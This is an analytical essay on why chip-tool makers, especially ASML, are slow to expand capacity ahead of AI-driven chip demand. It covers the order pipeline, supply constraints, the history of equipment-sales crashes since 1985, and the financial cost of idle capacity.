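# Why chip-tool makers are slow to add capacity ahead of demand

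## What chip-tool makers sell and how an order reaches them

Chip-tool makers, or toolmakers, build the machines that chip factories use to turn discs of silicon, called wafers, into chips. These machines are called wafer fab equipment (WFE), a term also used for the yearly market for them. Five companies dominate that market: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. Their customers, the chipmakers, buy heavily in some years and far less in others. After several crashes in orders, toolmakers tend to add capacity only after demand appears. That caution matters more widely now that AI developers want more chips than the factories can produce.

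A chip is made of patterned layers stacked on a wafer. To make one layer, a factory deposits a thin film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and projects a pattern onto the coating with light, a step known as lithography. It then bakes and develops the coating, etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, sometimes fires ions into the wafer to adjust its electrical properties, and strips off the remaining photoresist. The factory repeats this sequence for the next layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and can take six months, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025. Each toolmaker specialises in some of these steps.

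| Toolmaker | Main machines |
|---|---|
| ASML | Lithography; some measurement and inspection |
| Applied Materials | Deposition, etching, ion implantation, polishing |
| Lam Research | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
| Tokyo Electron | Photoresist coating and developing, deposition, etching, cleaning |
| KLA | Inspection and measurement of wafers between steps |

These ranges overlap. A chipmaker that cannot get enough etching machines from Lam can ask Applied Materials or Tokyo Electron, although its engineers must first qualify the new machine for their process. Chipmakers have no such choice for the finest patterns, which require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, because only ASML makes EUV systems. The standard type is called "low-NA", after the numerical aperture of its optics, a measure of how well they gather and focus light. The newer "high-NA" type prints finer features, and ASML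 expects it to start supporting volume production in 2027. Most of the figures below come from ASML and apply only partly to the other four companies, whose customers usually have an alternative.

Few companies buy the most advanced machines. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the leading logic chips (processors), while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most memory chips. ASML took 23.9% of its 2025 sales from a single customer and 38.0% from its two largest. It sold 327 lithography machines that year, so one customer's decision to delay a factory can change the year's results.

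### From a forecast to a signed order

An order for chip-making tools starts with someone who wants computing power. In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated how much more computing the AI developer Anthropic would need as it grew. He assumed that the company would add $60 billion of revenue over the next ten months. Generating that revenue would take roughly $40 billion of computing. The industry measures AI computing by the electric power it draws, and renting a gigawatt costs about $10 billion, so Anthropic would need four more gigawatts.

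An AI developer usually rents that capacity from a cloud company, which buys the chips from a designer such as Nvidia. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it orders processor wafers from a chipmaker, chiefly TSMC, and memory from others. Kandek (2026), in notes on the same figures, estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin generation requires about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the working memory beside the processor. Printing them takes about 3.5 EUV systems. Anthropic's four gigawatts would occupy about 14, along with the many deposition, etching and inspection machines that process the same wafers.

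Buyers along the chain differ in how firmly they commit. Nvidia committed early, securing more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027, ahead of Google and Amazon, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, an unsigned summary of the interview. Such a commitment gives TSMC a reason to buy tools, but the toolmaker gains nothing until TSMC passes the demand on.

An order reaches the toolmaker in stages. Chipmakers forecast the machines they will need and discuss those forecasts with the toolmaker in regular reviews. Once shared, a forecast becomes a soft order, which the toolmaker may plan around but the chipmaker can change or drop at little or no cost. Soft orders also include provisional reservations and the interest that some customers expressed in October 2026 in ordering machines for 2029 and even 2030. International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers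 Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reported that interest but gave no figure for the size of the orders.

A firm order is a signed purchase order that costs the customer something to cancel. In its 2025 results, ASML (2026) counts a machine in its backlog (orders not yet turned into sales) only after accepting a written authorization for it. ASML warns investors that customers may still reduce, cancel or delay orders, and reports that some have already changed the timing of theirs. A postponed delivery, which the industry calls a pushout, can hurt a toolmaker with a half-finished machine almost as much as a cancellation in the short run.

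The lead time, from firm order to delivery, is harder to determine because ASML does not disclose the delivery dates in its backlog, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. The backlog stood at €38.8 billion at the end of 2025. Total sales that year were €32.7 billion, of which heise online's *Lithography systems* attributes €8.2 billion to upgrades and maintenance. New machines therefore brought in about €24.5 billion, and at that pace the backlog would take about 19 months to deliver. This is the length of the queue, not the time ASML needs to build a machine. Some customers book far ahead by choice, and faster deliveries in 2026 would shorten the wait.

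After the tools are delivered, chips from a new production line take more than a year to reach the shops, according to heise online. A chipmaker who joined the end of the queue at the start of 2026 would therefore sell its first chips from those tools around the middle of 2028 or later. Anthropic's hypothetical growth covered ten months, so tools ordered in response would arrive too late, and the chips would have to come from factories that already have their machines. A chipmaker that orders new tools is betting on demand two or three years away.

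### What capacity means for a toolmaker

A toolmaker's capacity is the number of machines it can deliver in a year. This count is most useful within one type of machine. For example, ASML sold 327 lithography systems in 2025, down from 418 in 2024, but its total sales rose by 15.6%, partly because it sold more of the expensive EUV type.

The first limit on ASML's output is space in its cleanrooms, the halls with filtered air where it assembles and tests its machines. These cleanrooms are in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Each machine occupies a bay during assembly and again during testing, so the number of bays and the weeks each machine spends in them limit output. ASML can free bays sooner with what it calls fast shipments, in which its engineers do part of the final testing at the customer's factory. New cleanrooms take time to build, and ASML and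 its suppliers need permits before they can expand.

Adding staff also takes time. ASML writes that engineers with the expertise it needs are scarce and seldom available from other industries, so it trains its own. More than half of its 44,000 employees have worked there for less than five years. The company must also add field engineers as it ships more machines, since every EUV system needs installation, then maintenance and repair for as long as it runs.

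ASML buys in about 80% of its bill of materials and relies on some 900 suppliers for parts and modules. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German firm, is the only supplier of the lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and ASML says that Zeiss's production capacity limits the number of lithography systems it can make. A new cleanroom at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven would not increase output unless Zeiss also expanded. Zeiss and the other suppliers face the same dilemma as ASML, which expects them to build for steep long-term growth and also cope with short-term slumps.

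Finally, a toolmaker needs money to finance unfinished machines. It pays for parts and wages months before the customer accepts the finished system, and products with longer production cycles tie up more money. To raise output by half, the toolmaker must also finance a larger stock of unfinished machines before it receives any revenue from the extra ones.

Chipmakers measure a factory's capacity in wafers started per month, which depends on all the machines installed so far. A toolmaker's capacity is the number of machines it can add to that stock each year. By Kandek's figures, about 300 EUV systems were in use in early 2026 and ASML was shipping about 70 a year, enough to increase the installed base by a little under a quarter. Doubling ASML's output to 140 a year would raise that increase to just under half. To double the world's EUV stock within one year, ASML would have to ship 300 machines,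 more than four times its output.

Chip-making machines last for decades. About 95% of the systems that ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use. A chipmaker that is content with its present output therefore needs few new machines, so even a slowdown in chip demand can leave a toolmaker with few orders.

Toolmakers can also raise a factory's output without delivering a new machine. ASML, for example, sells upgrades that speed up older systems. Its current low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor. Chipmakers also need a finished cleanroom before they can use a new tool. In LongPort's account of the March interview, Dylan Patel says chipmakers' cleanrooms are the tightest constraint on wafer production in 2026 and 2027, and he expects toolmakers' output to become the limit later if AI computing keeps growing.

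### Demand that doubles every year

In a takeoff-scale surge, AI speeds up its own development and use, so demand for AI chips, and therefore for the tools that make them, doubles every year or faster for several years. The industry has grown far more slowly. Worldwide chip sales rose by about 7% a year between 2014 and 2024, and by more than 20% in 2025. ASML forecasts sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, which implies growth of 35% to 38%. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Together, the two increases would raise capacity by 69% in two years, while a takeoff-scale surge would raise demand by at least 300%.

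Chipmakers can cover some of the gap by making fewer other chips, but only until AI chips fill the advanced factories. Kandek notes that TSMC and others have already moved capacity from phone chips to AI chips, and that the phone maker Xiaomi is cutting production by half. At 3.5 EUV systems per gigawatt, the 300 machines in use could support about 86 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The roughly 700 systems projected by 2030 in the summary of the interview could support 200. If, for illustration, demand for new AI chips were 20 gigawatts in 2026 and doubled every year, it would reach 160 in 2029 and 320 in 2030, well above what those systems could support. Starting from 10 gigawatts would delay the shortfall by only one year.

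The ceiling is a rough estimate based on one analyst's ratio, which assumes about two million EUV exposures per gigawatt. That works out to about 65 exposures an hour for each machine, day and night, while ASML specifies 220 an hour for its current model. Slower exposures for difficult layers, older machines and stoppages explain some of the difference, but running the machines faster or designing chips with fewer EUV layers would raise the ceiling.

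ASML's building plans also affect the supposed ceiling on EUV output. The outside estimate from March 2026 had output rising from about 70 systems a year to a little over 100 by 2030. If ASML's planned increases of 30% apply to EUV systems as much as to its other machines, output would pass 100 in 2028. ASML expects supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, so it is looking for ways to exceed its 2028 plan. An outside estimate and a company plan aren't strictly comparable, but the two-year gap suggests that part of the ceiling depends on decisions toolmakers can still change.

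Other parts of the limit on tool output take longer to ease. A toolmaker that starts training EUV engineers and building optics plants in 2028 will still be short of both in 2029, whatever customers offer to pay. Had it started in 2026, it would have overcome many of these obstacles by then. How much of the limit is physical, and how much comes from a choice not to build early? The usual explanations for that choice are memories of past overcapacity, distrust of customers' forecasts, and the cost of capacity that may stand idle.

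## Booms and crashes in chip-tool sales since 1985

Tool sales swing far more than chip sales because chipmakers buy most of their tools to expand. Suppose a chipmaker owns 1,000 tools and replaces 50 a year. If it expands its stock of tools by 10% a year, it buys 150, 100 for growth and 50 as replacements. At 5% growth it buys 100, and at zero growth it buys 50. Halving the growth rate therefore cuts tool sales by a third, and stopping growth cuts them by two thirds, even though the factories make no fewer chips. Economists call this the accelerator effect.

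The faster the expansion, the further tool sales can fall when it slows. If the same chipmaker grows by 50% in one year, it buys 550 tools and ends the year with 1,500. If it then grows by 10% and replaces 5% of the larger fleet, it needs only 225 tools, 59% fewer than the year before. To buy 550 tools again, it would have to grow by about 32%. A toolmaker that had built capacity for 550 tools a year would have some of it idle the next year even if its customer expanded by 25%.

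Real purchases follow this arithmetic only loosely. Chipmakers also buy tools to move to finer patterns, and some do so in a slump. According to figures from the research firm Gartner in siliconindia's *Semiconductor manufacturing equipment spending drops 46 Percent in 2009*, makers of logic and mixed-signal chips cut their spending by only 26% that year because they concentrated on such upgrades. But a chipmaker with idle machines can also put off replacements, and it has a strong reason to fill those machines before ordering more. In a cost model in Dataquest's *Semiconductor Equipment and Materials Service 1985-1986 Newsletters and Bulletins* (1986), a memory chip cost $1.30 to make in a full factory and $3.71 in one running at a quarter of its capacity.

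Actual sales show the same gap between chips and tools. Chip sales grew by 1.3% in 2002, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA sees 19.8% revenue growth in 2003* (2003), while tool sales fell by 30%. In 2009 chip sales fell by 9%, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010), and tool sales fell by 46%. Toolmakers also get little warning. In the 1996 downturn, tool sales turned down only one quarter after chip sales, according to VLSI Research analysts cited by Semiconductor Digest.

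### The sales record

SEMI, the toolmakers' trade association, has collected worldwide sales figures since 1991 (Circuits Assembly, 2009). Its totals include machines for testing and packaging chips as well as wafer fab equipment, which makes up about 87% of its forecast for 2026. The table gives these totals in dollars not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | World equipment sales ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
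|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 25.5 | – |
| 2000 | 47.7 | +87% |
| 2001 | 28.1 | −41% |
| 2002 | 19.7 | −30% |
| 2003 | 22.2 | +12% |
| 2004 | 37.1 | +67% |
| 2005 | 32.9 | −11% |
| 2007 | 42.8 | – |
| 2008 | 29.5 | −31% |
| 2009 | 15.9 | −46% |
| 2010 | 39.5 | +148% |
| 2012 | 36.9 | −15% |
| 2013 | 31.6 | −14% |
| 2015 | 36.5 | −3% |
| 2019 | 59.8 | −7% |
| 2022 | 107.6 | – |
| 2023 | about 106 | −1% |
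| 2024 | 117.1 | +10% |
| 2025 | 135.1 | +15% |
| 2026 (July forecast) | 165.9 | +23% |
| 2028 (July forecast) | 229.5 | +38% over two years |

The crash of 1985 happened before SEMI's records begin. Time (1985) reported that chipmakers had hastily built plants and hired workers after personal computers became best sellers in 1983. Forecasters had expected computer sales to double in 1985, but the likely increase was about 30%. According to Dataquest, computer makers had also bought far more chips in 1984 than they needed and had to use up that stock. World chip sales fell by 15%, and North American sales by 27%, although people were buying more computers than ever.

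Tool purchases then fell. Japanese chipmakers cut their capital spending by 23% in 1985, their first cut since they entered the business in the early 1970s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Slump Beginning to Take Its Toll on Japanese Firms* (1985). An American government survey, *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Semiconductor Wafer Processing Equipment Industry*, found that toolmakers' shipments, employment and profits slumped in the mid-1980s. American toolmakers also lost much of their market share during the 1980s, so some of their losses outlasted the slump.

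In 1997 toolmakers misjudged the market just before it turned. That November, SEMI's members forecast growth for 1998 despite the financial crisis in Asia (Weiss, *Equipment Makers Challenge Market Gloom*). Orders had already stalled at about $3 billion a month, and by September 1998 they had fallen to $1.5 billion (Semiconductor Digest). *Summer doldrums slow down visits at front-end Semicon* (Jones-Bey, 1998) reported that toolmakers were receiving $69 of new orders for every $100 of equipment they shipped. A SEMI analyst blamed the slump on both the crisis and surplus chipmaking capacity. Chip sales fell by only 8.4% in 1998.

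Two years later toolmakers had their largest boom up to that time, followed by a crash that cut sales by 59% from 2000 to 2002. In the third quarter of 2001 they shipped $5.63 billion of equipment, down from $12.98 billion a year earlier, according to Vision Systems Design's *Worldwide semiconductor-equipment market dives 55.6%* (2001). Every region bought less, and Taiwan's purchases fell by 65% (Semiconductor Digest, 2002). SEMI's president named excess manufacturing capacity and a glut of chips among the causes, in Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI forecast shows equipment industry anticipates 38% decline in FY01*. Sales fell to a low of $19.7 billion in 2002 and recovered by only 12% in 2003 (Semiconductor Digest, 2004).

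The fall from 2007 to 2009 was slightly deeper, at 63%. It began with memory makers in Taiwan, who cut back severely in 2008 after record spending the year before, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *31% slide for equipment*. The global financial crisis then reduced purchases everywhere, and sales dropped to their lowest level since 1994. Sales grew 148% in 2010 (SEMI, 2011), so a toolmaker that had dismissed assembly staff in 2009 needed them back within months.

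Individual companies fared much the same. Applied Materials' annual revenue fell from about $9.6 billion in 2000 to $4.5 billion in 2003, and its workforce shrank from about 19,000 to 12,000. Lam's revenue halved between its 2001 and 2003 financial years, and Tokyo Electron's fell by 42% in the year to March 2002. In the next crash, ASML's sales dropped from about €3.8 billion in 2007 to €1.6 billion in 2009, and Lam's from $2.6 billion to $1.1 billion. Tokyo Electron's sales fell by 54% in the two years to March 2010. Late in 2008, Applied Materials announced about 1,800 job cuts and ASML about 1,000. Applied Materials' revenue fell by 38% in 2009, but according to siliconindia its market share rose from 13.2% to 15.1% because its competitors did even worse.

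A smaller downturn in 2005 shows how faster delivery can make a later fall worse. Semiconductor Digest (2006) reported VLSI Research's finding that toolmakers had worked hard in 2004 to build machines faster. They shipped more that year, but entered 2005 with small backlogs, and sales then fell more than expected. *Global Semiconductor Equipment Sales Reported Down in 2005* gives SEMI's figure for the drop as 11%, while VLSI Research, which counts a wider market, put it at 7%. A long backlog makes customers wait, but it gives the toolmaker work to do after new orders stop.

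### Whether the cycle has softened

Toolmakers have not had a crash like that of 2009 since. Their worst years since then were 2012, when sales fell by 15% (SEMI 2013), and 2013, when they fell by a further 14% (SEMI 2014). The combined fall was about 27%, less than half that of the two great crashes. Sales also fell by 3% in 2015 (SEMI 2016), 7% in 2019 and about 1% in 2023.

The long period without a crash after 2009 is probably more than luck. Toolmakers had four crashes in the 25 years from 1985 to 2009. If crashes had continued at random at the same rate, the chance of none in the next 16 years would be about 8%. That figure is too low because starting the count in a crash year raises the apparent rate, and it is also uncertain because it is based on only four crashes.

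Service income is one reason for a milder cycle. A chipmaker that stops expanding still has to maintain the machines it owns, and upgrades and maintenance made up about a quarter of ASML's sales in 2025. This income protects a toolmaker's profits and may help it survive a crash, but without making extra cleanrooms any less risky, because repair work done at customers' factories cannot fill cleanrooms built to assemble more machines.

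Toolmakers now also sell to a wider range of buyers, who do not always cut spending together. In 2019 Korean purchases fell by 44% while North American purchases rose by 40%, according to SEMI. In the third quarter of 2023, world sales were down 11% on the year, but SEMI's president pointed to strong Chinese demand for tools that make older types of chip, Circuits Assembly reported. Chinese chipmakers, with government support, are building factories partly to reduce their dependence on foreign chips. They bought $49.3 billion of equipment in 2025, or 36% of the world total, according to SEMI (2026). That year purchases fell by 41% in Europe and 20% in North America, but they rose by 90% in Taiwan and the world total grew.

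Some analysts, however, argued that toolmakers had merely postponed a crash. G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights took this view in *ASML's Miss* in October 2024, after ASML's quarterly orders came in at less than half of what investors expected. He wrote that chipmakers had spent heavily on tools for more than three years, partly because they feared shortages and political conflict. In 2023 their equipment spending relative to chip sales reached a level last seen about 20 years earlier, though by then they were using much less of their capacity. He calculated that existing and planned capacity could meet the demand expected in 2029.

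Demand soon grew faster than that calculation assumed. SEMI (2026) reported in December that tool sales rose 15% in 2025 and were 45% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Hutcheson could still be right about factories for older chips, since a surplus there does little to relieve a shortage of the most advanced ones. If he was wrong, it was about the level of demand in 2029, which nobody could know in 2024. A toolmaker deciding that year whether to build a new plant had to make the same guess.

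In SEMI's *The Plateau Paradox* (2025), Sungho Yoon compared spending on wafer-processing tools with wafer shipments. By the second quarter of 2025, spending had reached 244% of its level in early 2019, while shipments stood at only about 110%. Yoon concluded that chipmakers were paying for more complex processes and upgrades rather than for more capacity. If so, the tools bought in those years created less surplus capacity than the spending suggests. However, shipments measure the wafers that factories use, not the wafers they could process, so the same gap would appear if many new machines stood idle. SEMI (2026) reported in November that shipments had since picked up, rising 13.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This makes large-scale idleness less likely, although tool spending grew more than three times as fast.

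The cycle seems to have been milder while toolmakers had several independent sources of demand, but the AI boom is narrowing those sources again. China, Taiwan and Korea bought 79% of equipment in 2025, up from 74% in 2024, and SEMI attributed the growth in Taiwan and Korea largely to AI chips and the memory they need. In July, SEMI (2026) forecast that sales of tools for DRAM memory would rise 39% in 2026, again mainly because of AI. Selling to several countries would give toolmakers little protection if buyers there were all expanding for the same reason. Purchases fell in every region in 2001, 2008 and 2009.

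### Memory as an explanation for caution

Many of the people who now run toolmakers worked through at least one of these crashes, which may have made them cautious. Some evidence from other industries supports this idea. In *Shaped by Booms and Busts* (2017), Antoinette Schoar and Luo Zuo compared American chief executives who began their careers in a recession with those who began in better times. Because people can delay looking for work in a bad year, Schoar and Zuo also classified executives by the state of the economy when they turned 24, a typical age for a first job. Executives who started in recessions ran their firms more conservatively, investing less in plant and research, borrowing less and paying closer attention to costs.

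This applies only loosely to toolmakers. Living through a recession at 24 differs from closing a half-empty plant at 45. The executives studied also tended to end up at smaller firms, so part of the difference may arise because cautious managers and certain kinds of firms choose each other. The five large toolmakers have each had only a few chief executives since 1985, which is too few to repeat the comparison. Staff turnover can also erase the memory of a crash. ASML has so many recent hires that any memory of 2009 must lie with its senior managers or in its planning rules.

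Shipping is a counterexample. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied owners of dry bulk carriers, the ships that transport grain, coal and iron ore. Like chip tools, these ships take a long time to build and last for decades. When freight rates were high, owners paid more for used ships and ordered more new ones, then earned low returns on those investments. Greenwood and Hanson's explanation is that owners expected high earnings to last longer than they did and underestimated how many ships their competitors would order in response to the same rates. In their estimated model, even modest errors of this kind produce very large swings in prices and investment.

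Shipowners kept overbuilding after many crashes, so painful experience does not reliably make an industry cautious. Chipmakers closely resemble shipowners because they buy long-lived equipment and sell its output at fluctuating prices. Taiwan's memory makers in 2007 and computer-chip makers in 1983 both expanded in a boom while their competitors did the same. Toolmakers are more like shipyards. If a shipyard has seen its customers overorder before, holding back in a boom can be a sensible response to their mistakes, and bad memories aren't needed to explain it. The comparison is closest for ASML's EUV business, which has no competitor to take the orders it declines.

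The toolmakers' history is also evidence against the idea that they hold back simply because they remember past crashes. Their orders halved in 1998, yet two years later they shipped $47.7 billion of equipment, about 69% more than they had expected to ship in 1997. To do so, they had to add capacity while the last crash was fresh in their minds. A second, deeper crash then left them with far more capacity than they needed. SEMI's total for worldwide equipment sales was still below its 2000 level in 2015, so a toolmaker that had built for the 2000 peak could have waited some fifteen years for the market to return to it. Those figures would make anyone hesitate to build early, even a manager who joined the industry in 2016 and had not worked through either crash.

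SEMI has long compiled its forecasts from its members' estimates, so they give a rough measure of how optimistic toolmakers were at different times. In the middle of 2001, 71 companies answered its survey and on average expected sales of $34.6 billion in 2002, according to Vision Systems Design's *SEMI posts 40% decline in worldwide equipment shipments* (2001). Actual sales were 43% below that forecast. In late 2009, SEMI expected sales of $24.5 billion in 2010, but they came to $39.5 billion. Gartner was no more optimistic, predicting 38% growth in spending on wafer fab equipment in *Worldwide semiconductor industry capital spending will decline by 47.9 percent*.

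Forecasts for 2026 have also been too low. In December 2024, SEMI (2024) expected sales of $139 billion in 2026. It raised the forecast to $145 billion a year later (SEMI, 2025) and to $165.9 billion in July 2026, which still looks too low. Toolmakers sold $36.6 billion of equipment in the first quarter (SEMI, 2026) and $40.5 billion in the second (SEMI, September 2026). With the third quarter's $48.8 billion, sales reached about $126 billion in nine months. If fourth-quarter sales only match the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be near $175 billion, up 29% on 2025.

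Toolmakers were therefore too optimistic early in the 2001 crash, and too pessimistic at the bottom of the next crash and in the present boom. Two deep crashes may have taught them to lower their expectations, but the pattern fits equally well with forecasters adjusting too slowly whenever the market changes direction, whatever their past experience. Two crashes and one boom are too few to show which explanation is right.

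Sales figures alone cannot show why a toolmaker did not expand. A toolmaker's sales in a year are limited by both what its customers want and what it can build. In a slump, sales follow demand, but at the top of a boom they may be limited by capacity, and SEMI's total for that year omits orders that toolmakers turned away or put off. A company that refused to expand out of fear could therefore report the same sales as one that had no more orders to fill. Telling them apart requires data on toolmakers' order backlogs, how much they could have built, and what they stood to lose by building more.

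## What extra capacity costs a toolmaker

A toolmaker that expands too early pays for buildings, staff and parts it does not need. The loss depends on how much of that spending it can recover or stop once orders fall. Most of the figures below come from ASML's *Financial performance*, a chapter of its annual report for 2025. *ASML Holding N.V. financials*, an outside table that seems to follow the European version of the accounts, gives the value of ASML's buildings and equipment and the size of its dividends.

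| ASML, € billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Spending on buildings and equipment | 2.07 | 1.57 |
| Value of buildings and equipment at year end | 6.85 | 7.89 |
| Research and development | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| Cash from operations | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| Share buybacks | about 0.5 | about 6.0 |

ASML returned €8.5 billion to shareholders in 2025, about €2.55 billion through dividends and the rest through buybacks (purchases of its own shares).

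ASML's capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, fell by 24% in 2025 although sales grew. It dropped from 7.3% of sales in 2024 to 4.8% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was €402 million, slightly less than a year earlier, on sales of €8.8 billion (ASML, 2026). ASML spends about three times as much on research as on buildings and equipment.

Capital spending understates the cost of expansion because ASML also helps its suppliers to expand. By the end of 2025 it had lent its optics supplier, Carl Zeiss, €1.9 billion, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier, partly to pay for new plant. Adding that increase to ASML's 2025 capital spending would bring the total to about €2.0 billion, still only 6.3% of sales.

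### Which costs a toolmaker can escape

The costs of cleanrooms and test equipment are the hardest to recover. A cleanroom for assembling lithography machines needs filtered air, a very steady temperature and floors that damp vibration, and few other companies would pay for all of that. Test equipment made for one type of machine has almost no other buyer. If orders don't come, the toolmaker loses most of what it spent on both.

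The loss is smaller when only some products sell badly. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told analysts in July 2026 that the company rearranges its existing cleanrooms across all its products (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). After some refitting, ASML can therefore use space it no longer needs for one type of machine to build another. In a crash like the one in 2009, though, orders for every type fall together and the space stays empty.

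A toolmaker can cut its staff and its orders for parts, but it owes severance pay to the people it dismisses, loses the training it gave them, and may soon have to hire again, as toolmakers did in 2010. Suppose ASML hired 4,500 more people, about a tenth of its workforce, at €100,000 each a year. They would cost €450 million a year, while €1.57 billion of new buildings and equipment, written off evenly over ten years, would cost €157 million a year. ASML would commit more money to the buildings and equipment at the start, but after about three and a half years it would have spent more on the extra staff.

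A toolmaker that wants more optics or stages next year has to order them now, and if it cancels, the supplier may already have bought materials and hired workers. Some parts also fit only one model. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said on the same call that ASML would stop making its older EUV model, the NXE:3600D, around the end of 2026 because it would run out of the Zeiss optics made for that machine. Surplus optics would have been a problem too, because chipmakers were moving away from that model. ASML has also lent money to Zeiss. If demand collapsed, ASML would be waiting for repayment from a supplier that had idle plants and that it could not let fail.

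A toolmaker can postpone other costs. It can buy land, obtain permits and put up the shell of a building, then leave it bare until orders justify the air filtration, test bays and cranes. Hiring can wait until the building is fitted out. The shell is still a gamble, but a smaller one, and having it ready removes some of the slowest steps from a later expansion. This works only if the remaining steps are quick. If suppliers need two years to deliver more optics, an empty shell saves little time unless the suppliers have prepared as well.

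The toolmaker also spends money on unfinished machines, but only once it starts building them. This spending can be far larger than the cost of buildings. In the first quarter of 2026, inventory, unpaid bills, customers' advance payments and similar items together absorbed €5.2 billion of ASML's cash, about 13 times that quarter's capital spending. Not all of that went into machines, because the total also depends on when customers pay and when taxes are due. By the end of June, ASML's cash and short-term investments had fallen to €7.6 billion, from €13.3 billion at the start of the year.

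A toolmaker recovers much of this money when customers pay. ASML's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was €11.4 billion in the third quarter, more than double its net profit of €4.96 billion, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *ASML (Q3 Results)* (2026). Advance payments probably explain much of the difference, since ASML now asks customers for large deposits when they order. An expanding toolmaker therefore needs enough cash to get through a few quarters of weak cash flow, and customers can supply some of it.

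### How a fall in sales becomes a larger fall in profit

When sales fall, a toolmaker buys fewer parts, but it still pays for its cleanrooms, its engineers and most of its research. Research is especially hard to cut because chipmakers keep buying tools for finer patterns even in a slump, and a toolmaker that falls behind loses those sales too.

For example, ASML's sales fell by 46% between 2008 and 2009, from €2.95 billion to €1.60 billion, and a net profit of about €320 million became a net loss of about €150 million. ASML had announced job cuts late in 2008, but its costs, including taxes, fell by only a third, from about €2.63 billion to €1.75 billion. For every €100 of lost sales, costs fell by about €65 and profit by about €35. If costs had fallen in proportion to sales, ASML would have made a profit of about €170 million in 2009.

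ASML is much more profitable now, so it could absorb a larger shock. The table below applies a 58% fall, as large as the one from 2007 to 2009, to its 2025 sales of new machines and leaves service income and spending on research and administration unchanged. In the middle column, the cost of making machines falls as fast as sales. In the last column, half of that cost is fixed.

| € billion | 2025 actual | Machine sales down 58%, production costs fall equally | Machine sales down 58%, half of production costs fixed |
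|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 32.7 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Cost of making machines | 11.4 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Cost of services and upgrades | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Research and development | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Sales and administration | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Operating profit | 11.3 | 3.7 | 0.4 |

Total sales fall by 43% in both cases, while operating profit falls by 67% in one and by 96% in the other. The actual fall in profit would probably be between the two, because ASML buys most of its materials from suppliers and could reduce those orders, but it could not dismiss assembly workers or give up buildings as quickly.

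The early expansion described above would add costs of €157 million a year for idle buildings and equipment and €450 million for idle staff. In 2025 this would have taken about 5% of operating profit. In the middle column it would take 16%, and in the last it would turn the small profit into a loss of about €0.2 billion. Toolmakers have idle capacity mostly in bad years, when it takes a larger share of profit.

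ASML would still survive any of these outcomes, largely because of its service business. That business earned €4.2 billion in 2025 before research and administrative costs, nearly enough to pay for all of ASML's research. ASML may do slightly worse than the table shows, since service income includes upgrades that chipmakers could postpone. A toolmaker with direct competitors may also be less able to absorb losses than ASML, because its customers can push prices down when orders are scarce.

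### Whether expansion is too expensive

ASML could afford to build more. In 2025 it spent nearly four times as much on buying back its own shares as on buildings and equipment. It also paid €1.3 billion, almost as much as its capital spending for the year, for a stake of about 11% in Mistral AI, a French developer of language models.

The gap widened in 2026. ASML (2026) reported buying about €1.1 billion of its shares in the second quarter, and Hargreaves Lansdown gives about €4.1 billion for the third. The larger figure is plausible because ASML spent about €78 million on its shares each trading day in the last week of July and continued at that pace the following week (ASML, 2026). At that rate, €4.1 billion would take about 52 of the quarter's roughly 65 trading days. ASML spent €782 million in those two weeks alone, about half of its capital spending for all of 2025.

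Extra capacity would also pay for itself quickly if customers used it. A low-NA EUV system sells for about $200 million, or roughly €180 million. ASML's gross margin on machine sales was about 53% in 2025. If EUV systems earned that average margin, the gross profit on about 17 extra machines would cover another €1.57 billion of buildings and equipment. ASML plans to make about 20 more low-NA systems in 2027 than in 2026, so a single year's increase of that size would cover the spending.

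If those machines never sold, ASML would lose the €1.57 billion, equal to 14% of its operating profit in 2025. That is less than the company spent buying back its shares in the third quarter of 2026, so the direct cost of idle buildings does not explain ASML's caution well. The cost of idle staff and suppliers explains somewhat more, because it recurs every year.

A company usually returns cash to shareholders when it has money left after funding the projects it considers worthwhile. The buybacks therefore suggest that ASML had enough cash for a larger expansion, but not that it turned down a good one. Its managers may have thought that extra machines would not sell, that suppliers could not support them, or that customers would wait.

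ASML bought the €1.1 billion and the €4.1 billion of shares before it publicly admitted a shortage, though its managers may have seen one coming. In July Fouquet told analysts that ASML had the capacity to meet demand, although customers were still revising their plans for 2027 and 2028. In mid-October, after the third quarter had ended, he acknowledged that supply would fall short in both years, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

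The company also could not have turned that cash into machines for 2027. Fouquet said in July that ASML could reach its planned output for 2027 and 2028 within its existing cleanrooms, and the open question was how fast it could execute. Khaleej Times reports that the first phase of ASML's expansion in Eindhoven will not open before 2029. Spending on buildings therefore does little to ease the shortage ASML expects over the next two years.

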